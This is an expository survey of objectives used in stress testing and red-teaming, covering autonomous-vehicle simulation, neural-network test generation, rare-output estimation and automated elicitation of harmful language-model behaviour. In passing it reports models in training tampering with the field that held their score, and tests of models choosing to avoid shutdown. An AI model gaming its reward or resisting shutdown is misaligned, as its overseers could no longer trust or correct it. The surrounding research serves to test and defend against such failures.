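Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a simulated system can fail. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, apply it to a car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. At each step, the search chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. It tries to maximise a total reward with three parts:

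- A collision ends the run with a reward of 0.
- Every earlier step costs an amount that grows with how unusual the chosen action is.
- A run that ends without a collision costs 100,000, plus 10,000 for each metre between the pedestrian and the car at the end.

The "bonus" for a failure is thus the absence of a large penalty. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this penalty must be large enough that even a very unlikely failure scores better than any run without a failure. Among runs that fail, scores differ only by the penalties for the actions, so the most likely failure scores best.

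Without the distance term, until the search finds a collision, the reward distinguishes runs only by how likely their actions were. As Koren and Kochenderfer point out, a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely actions, so a search that learns to prefer likely ones may move away from failures. The distance term corrects this by adding a larger penalty when the pedestrian ends farther from the car. On top of the penalties for its actions, a run receives a penalty of 110,000 if it ends with the pedestrian 1 metre from the car and 150,000 if it ends at 5 metres. According to *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the term brings the pedestrian closer to the car in early trials and makes the search converge faster.

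Koren and Kochenderfer tested three search methods with and without the distance term. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the actions. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of action sequences and spends more runs on the promising ones. Go-explore stores the points it has reached and starts new runs from them. The table shows which methods found a collision within 100 iterations.

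| Scenario | Distance term | Pedestrian's start, from the lane's centre | Steps | Reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 4 m | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | No | 6 m | 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard | No | 6 m | 100, each half as long | No | No | Yes |

The results fit the argument for a distance term but do not isolate its effect, because the pedestrian's starting point also changed. In the easy scenario, average behaviour was enough to cause a collision. The medium and hard scenarios differ only in the number and length of the steps, so comparing them shows that a search without a distance term has more trouble when it must choose a longer sequence of actions. Go-explore's success in both shows that systematic exploration can partly make up for the lack of a distance term.

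The formula for this distance counts only how far apart the car and pedestrian are at the end of the run, so the search can favour a safe stop over a near-miss. If the car misses the pedestrian by 20 centimetres and they end up 15 metres apart, the loss is 250,000. If the car stops safely 3 metres from a waiting pedestrian, the loss is 130,000. Using the smallest distance during the run would reverse that order.

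A search can also find collisions that reveal little about the car, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) therefore replaces the distance with the share of time steps in which the car behaved improperly under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) driving rules. A collision counts as a failure only if that share exceeds a set level. This aims the search at crashes that are the car's fault, but it makes the objective partly flat again, like a binary signal. Under RSS, an action is improper only if a collision is already imminent and the car is not responding properly, so all runs without such an action score the same.

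### The confidence gap in DeepJanus and DeepHyperion

Software testers have applied these ideas to neural networks, mostly with objectives based on confidence. Riccio and Tonella's tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs where the model gets one right and the other wrong. For handwritten digits, it scores each input by the probability of the expected class minus that of its strongest rival (the probability margin with its sign reversed), so a low positive score is a near-miss and a negative score is an error. For driving, the score is the distance from the edge of the lane.

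The tool multiplies the scores of the two inputs and tries to make the product small. If the model gets both right with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.30. If the first score falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.05. Two errors with scores of −0.5 and −0.4 also give a positive product, 0.20, so the search moves towards the decision boundary from either side. Once one input is right and the other wrong, the objective is fixed at −1, so a more confident error doesn't lower it further.

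A second objective rewards pairs whose members are close to each other and far from the pairs already found. Riccio and Tonella added the reward for distance from earlier pairs after the search got stuck in a tiny part of the boundary in trial runs.

DeepHyperion, by Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), minimises the same two scores, but for single inputs. It sorts inputs into the cells of a map by features people can recognise, such as how bold a digit is and how broken its strokes are. Each cell keeps the input with the lowest score so far, whether or not it causes an error. To create a new input, the tool picks a filled cell at random and slightly changes its digit or road.

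The score therefore determines only which of two inputs with similar features is kept. If the best digit in a cell has a score of 0.03, the model nearly fails on digits of that kind, while a best score of 0.90 means that the tool has not yet found a near-failure there. With a binary error signal, the two cells would look the same, and the tool would have no basis for replacing one correctly classified digit with another.

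Neither study measures how much the confidence gap contributes, because the tools compared in each differ in several ways at once. Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus, which moves the control points of the curves that form a digit, with DLFuzz, which changes pixels directly and follows gradients of a different objective. Zohdinasab and colleagues also compared complete tools.

### Cross-entropy in SENSEI and HyNeA

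*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents SENSEI, which searches for images that a network finds difficult during training. For each image, SENSEI keeps a small population of changes, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10% of the image's size. It combines and mutates these changes, then trains the network on the version of the image with the highest cross-entropy.

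Gao and colleagues also ran the search with a different objective, neuron coverage, which measures how many of the network's internal units respond strongly to an input. They judged each objective by the trained network's accuracy on test images, counting an image as correct only if the network got every altered version in a fixed set right. Accuracy averaged 80.1% with cross-entropy and 79.2% with neuron coverage across five image collections. Neuron coverage was slightly better on one collection and increased training time by 50%. This comparison isolates the objective's effect on the retrained network's accuracy, but it does not show which objective finds more failures.

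A second experiment compares confidence with a binary signal more directly. It uses a faster version of SENSEI that skips images the network already handles well, as judged by one of two rules. The first rule skips an image if the network classifies it and all its tested variants correctly. The second requires a cross-entropy of at most 0.001, which means a true-class probability of at least 99.9%.

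| Image collection | Skip if all answers are right | Skip if all losses are low |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.08% | 86.13% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 64.33% | 78.63% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 49.35% | 69.40% |
| IMDB (faces) | 63.00% | 81.09% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 63.42% | 79.65% |

The right-or-wrong rule skips near-misses, while the loss rule keeps them in the search. The average difference is about 15 percentage points, but not all of it comes from better information, because the loss rule also skips fewer images and so trains the network on more difficult ones. When Gao and colleagues loosened the loss limit from 0.001 to 0.1 for one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 51.7% and training took about a third as long. A fair test would let both rules skip the same number of images. The experiment also compares only ways of choosing which images to search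 around, since cross-entropy guided the search itself under both rules.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that uses gradients instead of a population. HyNeA starts with an image from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures. It then trains a small extra network to adjust the generation process until the model under test gives a chosen wrong answer. For image classifiers, the loss is an equally weighted sum of the cross-entropy for the chosen class and the pixel distance from the first image. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, cross-entropy worked much more reliably in such a sum than a plain probability did.

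On three ImageNet classifiers, HyNeA produced the chosen error in every case and needed an average of 17 to 25 runs of the classifier. Mimicry, an earlier tool that evolves a population of images, caused errors in 82% to 95% of cases and needed about 2,500 runs. Weissl and colleagues gave Mimicry the same loss terms, so the objective cannot explain the difference, but the tools also differ in their search methods and image generators. HyNeA saved much less time than runs, taking 64 to 98 seconds per image compared with 109 to 121 for Mimicry, because it must compute gradients through the whole generation process.

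### Objectives for tests without a correct label

All these objectives require the tester to know the right answer, or at least to have a wrong one in mind. A newly generated scene may not have a label. Coverage measures avoid this problem by rewarding inputs that make the network behave in new ways, on the assumption that unfamiliar behaviour is more likely to include errors. They do not measure how close an answer is to being wrong, so they do not reward near-misses as such.

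The evidence for that assumption is weak. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) notes that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily make a test better at finding defects. *RobOT*, a paper on tests for robustness, cites studies that found only a limited correlation between tests generated with existing measures and a model's robustness. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

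*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures on four image collections. After each network was retrained on the failures found, its accuracy on other generated images it had not seen rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, with only modest differences between the measures. Average search time, however, ranged from about two hours to more than two days. Since the gains were similar, the changes applied to the images may matter more than the measure that guides them. All seven are coverage measures, so the study does not show whether a confidence objective would have done better.

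Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, provide a more direct comparison. They tested a network that labels every pixel of a Mars landscape as soil, sand, bedrock or rock. Their simulator could supply the correct labels, which let them compare a search guided by the true error with four that did not use labels:

- Flipping compares the prediction for a mirrored image with the mirror image of the original prediction.
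- Noise compares the predictions before and after adding random noise to the image.
- Surprise adequacy measures how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on the training images.
- Dropout uncertainty runs the network five times with random units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary.

The searches used the same algorithm and image generator, and each ran ten times. The table shows the overlap between predicted and correct regions in the images found, averaged over classes. The overlap for a class is the number of pixels correctly labelled as that class divided by the number that belong to it in either the prediction or the truth. A lower figure means the search found worse errors.

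| Objective | Median overlap | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| True error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random choice, no objective | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Three of the label-free objectives did about as well as the true error, and flipping did slightly better. Attaoui and Pastore suggest that flipping works because it detects a real fault. If the two predictions disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But a network that makes the same mistake on both images still gets a perfect score. The flipping and noise objectives also benefited from using copies of the network that Attaoui and Pastore had trained further on flipped or noisy images, so that the alteration alone would not cause errors.

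Dropout uncertainty was barely better than random choice. This may be because a network can be consistently wrong, in which case its predictions vary little. Another possible cause is the sign of the objective. The search minimises its objective, which the paper defines as the variance itself, so unless the code reverses the sign, the search favoured images on which the network's predictions agreed.

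## Answer probabilities and judged failures in language models

When a model's output is text, a failure is usually a judgment about the whole answer, such as that it contains a false statement or advice that would harm the person who asked. The model does not output a number for how close an answer came to being judged a failure, so testers use the probability of a single token (a word or part of a word), the probability of a complete answer, or a graded score from a judge, usually another language model.

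### The log-probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. These products soon become tiny, so testers add logarithms instead:

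ln p(answer | prompt) = ln p(token 1 | prompt) + ln p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and wants to know how close the model is to answering "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Suppose also that each word is one token.

| Token | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
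| Logarithm | −0.105 | −0.051 | −0.010 | −0.020 | −0.010 | −3.912 |

The logarithms add up to about −4.11, which corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. If the program always picks the most probable token, the model never gives this answer and the binary error signal is 0. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, the answer appears about once in 61 tries. A search over prompts can use the log-probability in both cases, because a prompt that raises it to −3.5 is progress even if no wrong answer has appeared yet.

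The objective can also rise without progress towards the failure. The first five words fit both the right answer and the wrong one, so a prompt that made them certain would raise the sum to −3.91, but "Sydney" would still follow them only 2% of the time.

A second problem is that a model can word the same mistake in different ways, such as "Sydney" and "It's Sydney". The model's chance of making the mistake is the total probability of all such answers, so the probability of any one of them is only a lower bound. A prompt that asks for a one-word answer would sharply lower the log-probability of a full-sentence answer, even if it made the model more likely to name Sydney.

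Longer answers also tend to have lower total probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about one in 38,000. Log-probability is therefore better for comparing the same answer across prompts than for comparing answers of different lengths.

### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of the wording problem because the tester lists the possible answers. The tester computes the probability of each option and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. As with image classifiers, whether the model is right depends on both the probability of the correct option and how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones.

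A language model may give much of its probability to text that is not among the options. Testers therefore divide each option's probability by the total for all the options, and the classifier thresholds of 1/2 and 1/K apply only to the resulting shares. In the invented example below, the answer changes from right to wrong even though the correct option's probability doubles.

| | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Answer |
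|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.03 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 50% | Right |
| Second model | 0.06 | 0.12, 0.01, 0.01 | 30% | Wrong |

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines how the choice of score affects predictions of a model's performance from its training computation. The researchers tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training computation and score across the versions in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the correct option's log-probability. The figure fell to about 40% when the score was the correct option's share of the total probability given to the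 listed options, and it was lower still for accuracy.

The Brier score is continuous, but it did not solve the problem. It sums the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It correlated with computation about as well as the correct option's share did. The correlation fell when the score began to depend on the wrong options, whose probabilities could differ by several orders of magnitude even when the correct option's probability was the same.

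This experiment compared models at different stages and sizes, whereas a search compares prompts for one model. The same arithmetic applies to both, so a prompt that lowers the correct option's probability may lower the wrong options' probabilities even more. A tester can get the equivalent of the logit margin by subtracting the correct option's log-probability from that of the most probable wrong option.

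### Why a yes-or-no reward is almost always zero

Some failures are so rare that testers seldom see one. If a model fails in one of every 100,000 answers to a prompt, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no failures 99% of the time. For a prompt with a failure rate of one in ten million, a sample that size would almost certainly contain no failures either, so counting failures does not show which prompt is more dangerous. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰.

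Rare failures also make it hard to train a second model to write the test prompts. Testers can train it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward prompts more likely. If the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, nearly every prompt gets 0 and the second model has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for an input vanishes when its reward hardly varies. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is only 0.001 when p is one in a million.

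An answer's log-probability is informative even when the answer never appears in samples. A tester with access to token probabilities can compute it in one pass through the model, even for an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹², which would appear on average about once in a trillion samples.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use answer probabilities to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. Each answer either shows the behaviour or does not, but the elicitation probability is continuous, so it can rank queries that have never produced a failure.

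Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a query as dangerous as the worst of 100,000, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the test.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
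3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the most dangerous query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the most dangerous in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but does not guarantee one.

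The main experiment used 19 topics on which a model should withhold dangerous information, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Jones and colleagues tested two versions of Claude from 2024 and the base models behind them. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the top ten. The table shows average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

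| Forecast | Top-ten method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is large, a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, and the share was 86% when Jones and colleagues predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is usually informative but sometimes fails badly. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because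 they make a model look safer than it is.

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Most of these results measure the probability of one fixed answer or of a keyword within it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed answer misses other wordings, and that the keyword's probability assumes someone can write the start of the model's answer. They therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and at least 100 sampled answers to each. They counted an answer as a failure if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average absolute error of 0.172, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether it would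 exceed 0.5. Checking sampled answers measures the behaviour more directly, but a keyword can also appear in a harmless answer.

Jones and colleagues also forecast when a model would choose an undesirable action, such as avoiding a shutdown, in questions with two options. The model chooses the action when its probability is above 0.5. Their forecasts of each question's highest probability across 100,000 machine-written system prompts (standing instructions that set the model's role) were off by an average of 0.05. The average error rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is the more useful case to forecast because the failure has not yet appeared. The model's choices on such questions may differ from its behavior in open-ended tasks.

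The forecasts can help a tester decide whether to generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Jones and colleagues tested this in 223 comparisons of which option would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in most comparisons. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

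All these forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries. They also extend to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, while a widely used model may receive billions.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler problem in which they could check the answers. They estimated how often small language models, given random inputs, would assign the highest logit to a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They used eight kinds of input, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, then selected 256 target tokens for each model and kind of input, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could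 use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, so plain sampling would almost never produce a target token.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which searches for failures and then corrects for the search. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x, one method samples inputs in proportion to

p(x) · exp(target logit / T)

where T controls how strongly the search favours a high target logit. A failure then counts as less than one failure if the search made its input more likely. For example, if 2% of the sampled inputs produce the target token, and the search made each of these a million times more likely than normal, the estimated probability is 0.02 × 10⁻⁶, or two in 100 million. The continuous logit guides the sampling, while the binary signal determines which inputs count.

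The other two methods can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. One records the target token's logit minus the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a normal distribution to these differences, and uses it to calculate the probability that the difference reaches zero. It did little better than giving the same estimate for every token. A continuous margin is therefore not enough for an accurate estimate, because the result depends on the shape of the distribution far from the observed values.

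The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the internal activations from each input into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, so 65,000 inputs give about four billion pairs. It still did worse than both forms of importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless argue for methods that do not depend on search. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

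Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs and found that importance sampling often missed every failure for the rarest tokens, and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by fitting a correction to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know.

Parulekar and Liu's method searches the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Its objective is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and the method works towards a value of zero through a series of easier thresholds, as splitting methods do. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model.

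The ranking changed under the loss Wu and Hilton used, which penalises a tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as much as a tenfold overestimate. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it beat Parulekar and Liu's method under this loss. The best method therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse. The benchmark covers only tiny models and single tokens, so it is also unclear how well any of these methods would work on large models.

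Other work from 2026 deals with whole answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* favours answers with a high value on a continuous score, such as log-probability or readability, then corrects for this bias. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the search step, which cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It tests this search on answers that contain a particular token, scoring text higher when that token is more likely to come next. This score is closely tied to the failure, but a judged failure such as bad medical advice has no single token on which to base such a score.

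*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common, samples from this altered "proposal" model, and reweights the answers by their probability under the original. The altered model can also generate only the opening of an answer, with the original generating the rest, which keeps the two models' probabilities closer together. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method needs far fewer samples than plain sampling.

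### Propensity bounds

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses a proposal model to guide the search for prompts. It trains "investigator agents", language models that learn by reinforcement learning to write prompts that bring out a described behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, by Li and colleagues, presents an earlier version that raised the likelihood of the target model producing the chosen behaviour. That version's prompts caused false statements 85% of the time.

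In the recorded talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains that a reward based on sampled answers was too sparse for very rare behaviours. In 2025 Transluce therefore introduced the propensity bound (PRBO), which uses answers from a separate proposal model to give a smoother reward. The bound is a lower limit on how often and how strongly the target model's answers meet a written description.

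A standard inequality shows how such a bound can work. Let p(y) be the target model's probability of answer y, q(y) the proposal's probability of the same answer, and r(y) a judge's score between 0 and 1. The target's average score, R, then satisfies

ln R ≥ average over answers from q of [ln r(y) + ln p(y) − ln q(y)]

Suppose every answer from the proposal scores 1, and the answers' average log-probability is −25 under the proposal and −40 under the target. The right-hand side is −15, so R is at least e⁻¹⁵, or about three in ten million. If a new prompt raises the target's average to −38, the bound rises to about two in a million. Ten thousand answers sampled from the target would probably contain no failure for either prompt, but the bound shows that the second prompt is better.

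The inequality also shows why the judge's score should be graded. If r(y) is 0 for even one answer that the proposal can generate, its logarithm is minus infinity and the bound is uninformative. A score with a small positive minimum avoids this.

Maximising a lower bound follows the advice of Robey and colleagues for image classifiers, since a high value guarantees a tendency to fail, provided the judge is right. A low value does not show that the behaviour is rare, because the proposal may generate failures in words that the target would never produce, while the target fails in a different way. The bound is exact only if the proposal samples each answer in proportion to p(y) · r(y), and sampling from that distribution is as hard as the original problem.

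3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a careers page that summarises the lab's research, lists Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as the models tested. The agents found previously unknown behaviours, including cases where a model encouraged self-harm in reply to a prompt that seemed ordinary. The bound can therefore lead a search to real failures, but measuring how much it contributed would require a comparison with the same agents trained on a yes-or-no reward.

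### Graded scores from a judge

Language model judges let testers search for failures that no fixed answer or keyword can define. The tester writes a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and the judge scores each answer against it. A question such as "Does this code contain any bugs?" gives a binary signal if the judge must reply yes or no. A score from 1 to 10 is more useful to a search, because a rise from 2 to 4 shows progress even if an answer must score 9 to count as a failure.

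A higher score on such a scale does not necessarily mean the model is closer to failing. An answer that scores 4 may be mildly bad and never become serious, while one that scores 1 may come from a prompt that produces a disastrous answer once in a thousand tries. People also disagree about what the criteria mean. Schwettmann gives the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI notes that testers usually check rubric-based judges against only a small set of human preferences.

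A judge's mistakes matter more in a search, because the search looks for whatever raises the judge's score. If the judge confuses politeness with sycophancy, the search may produce prompts that get very polite answers. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a related problem in training. Models learned to exploit the weaknesses in all four simulated settings, and in one they altered the field that held their score instead of doing the task. An investigator agent trained on a judge's score has the same incentive, although it learns to write test prompts rather than answer them.

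Testers can use the graded score only to guide the search and count failures with a separate yes-or-no verdict, much as Gowal and colleagues separate the surrogate from the 0-1 loss. With image classifiers, this verdict is reliable because the correct label is known. When a second language model gives the verdict, it may share the first one's mistakes, so people still need to read a sample of the answers it counts as failures.

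## How the objective shapes the failures found

Two searches can succeed equally often and still return different failures. One may return images that the model misclassifies by a small margin, while the other returns images that it misclassifies with near certainty. The searches may also lead the model to different wrong answers, and some of the "failures" may be images on which a person would agree with the model. A success rate shows none of this, nor how often the model would fail on ordinary inputs.

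### Narrow and confident failures

A search that stops at the first wrong answer usually returns an input just past the decision boundary, because its last step was small. For the cat picture, it would stop at the version the model calls a dog with a probability of only 49%. If the search kept raising the logit margin, it might end at logits of 1, 6 and 1, which give dog a probability of 99%. The binary error signal is 1 in both cases.

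Carlini and Wagner let the tester choose between these outcomes with a confidence parameter, κ. Their search minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times

f = max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

Increasing the target's lead lowers f until the lead reaches κ. Beyond that point, f stays at −κ and has no slope, so only the distance term affects the search. It pulls the image back towards the original, and the search settles where the lead is about κ. This is the decision boundary when κ = 0. At κ = 20, the target class is about 485 million times as probable as the next most likely class.

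Small disturbances can undo a failure on the boundary. The search treats pixel values as continuous, but a saved image stores only discrete values, and Carlini and Wagner note that rounding to these slightly weakens the attack. Where necessary, they repaired the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which always worked.

Moving the image to a different model is a larger disturbance, because the second model's decision boundary lies elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on MNIST, each with half of the training images, and tested whether images found to fool one also fooled the other. The success rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. They recommend testing any new defence this way, which works even if the defence blocks gradients completely,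 because the search runs on an ordinary model.

Some of the better transfer may come from larger perturbations. Raising κ can only increase the smallest perturbation that meets the confidence requirement, and this search set no fixed limit on perturbation size. Repeating the test at one perturbation size would show how much confidence itself contributes.

PGD with a fixed budget has no term penalizing distance from the original image, so it can go well past the decision boundary if it runs for all its steps. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) introduced a loss called Jitter that favors smaller perturbations. Once the model misclassifies the image, Jitter divides the objective by the size of the perturbation, and the search keeps a new image only if the model also misclassifies it. Over 19 CIFAR-10 models,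 the average L2 perturbation was 0.19 with Jitter, 0.52 with cross-entropy, 0.55 with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) and 0.56 with the logit margin.

For one model, Schwinn and colleagues measured the logit margin along the straight line from each original image to its final perturbed version. The average margin crossed zero 42% of the way for cross-entropy and 63% for Jitter, their loss. They attribute the later crossing to random noise in Jitter, which makes the search explore more. Shrinking the perturbation would also delay the crossing, because it brings the end of the line closer to the boundary.

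### When the search starts to draw the target

Continuing to raise the classifier's loss after its first error can also change what a picture shows. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) to draw digits that a classifier gets wrong. A GAN consists of a generator, which draws images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Tsai's generator receives the digit to draw, the wrong answer the classifier should give, and random noise. Its training loss combines the usual GAN loss with an attack loss, which is the classifier's cross-entropy for the chosen wrong answer.

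Tsai compared two forms of the attack loss. The plain form averages the cross-entropy over all images. The masked form counts an image only while the classifier has not yet given the chosen wrong answer.

Suppose the generator draws a 7 and the classifier gives "2" a probability of 60%. In the plain form, the attack loss is 0.51 and would fall to 0.01 if the probability rose to 99%, so the generator can still lower the attack loss by making the 7 look more like a 2. In the masked form, the attack loss is already 0, so only the GAN loss still affects the drawing.

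With the plain loss but not the masked loss, 1s and 7s meant to get the answer "2" developed spots at their ends that made them look more like 2s. Tsai judged this by eye from sample images, so the experiment shows the kind of change to expect but not how often it happens.

A search without a GAN can make a network output the target class for an image that looks nothing like it. Carlini and Wagner started from completely black and white images and looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify them as each digit. None of the results looked like the target digit, although an earlier, weaker attack had produced recognisable versions of 0, 2, 3 and 5 from a black image. The GAN probably behaves differently because its discriminator penalises meaningless specks, so adding features of the target digit becomes the easiest way to raise the network's confidence.

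### Which wrong answers a search reaches

A search may return many failures of the same kind. Schwinn and colleagues attacked 19 models trained to resist attacks, using Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Most of the errors fell between a few pairs of classes. Of about 1,000 car images, the models misclassified 225 on average, labelling 135 of these as trucks and only one as a horse. Of 725 misclassified cat images, they labelled 243 as dogs and eight as cars.

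Real similarity between the classes explains some of this concentration. For example, every model misclassified a golf cart and an ambulance, both labelled "car", as trucks. Other commonly confused pairs, such as planes and ships, often share a background. The models also often failed on the same images. Of the 10,000 test images, the 17 most robust models all withstood the attack on 3,319 and all failed on 2,471.

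The objective can also narrow the search, because an untargeted margin pushes toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest. Schwinn and colleagues designed Jitter to make the search try other wrong classes.

1. Divide all the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiply them by 10 and apply softmax. This removes the effect of the model's logit scale.
2. Add a small random number to each of the resulting probabilities.
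3. Compute the Euclidean distance between this list and the ideal output, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The search tries to increase this distance.

Without the noise, the distance is larger when a single wrong class has most of the remaining probability. If the correct class has 40%, the distance is 0.85 when one wrong class has the other 60% and 0.63 when nine wrong classes share it equally.

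The noise changes which wrong class the search moves towards most strongly at each step, because the slope of the distance for each class is proportional to that class's noisy value. Suppose two wrong classes have confidences of 0.10 and 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The weaker class then gets the larger value in about 36% of steps, so the search sometimes moves towards a class that a margin would not include.

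Jitter gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the logit margin and the DLR on all 19 models. The median gap between Jitter and the best of those three was about half a percentage point, and the largest was 13.8 points. On the model with the largest gap, rescaling the logits accounted for most of the drop, lowering accuracy under cross-entropy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Switching to the Euclidean distance then lowered it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%.

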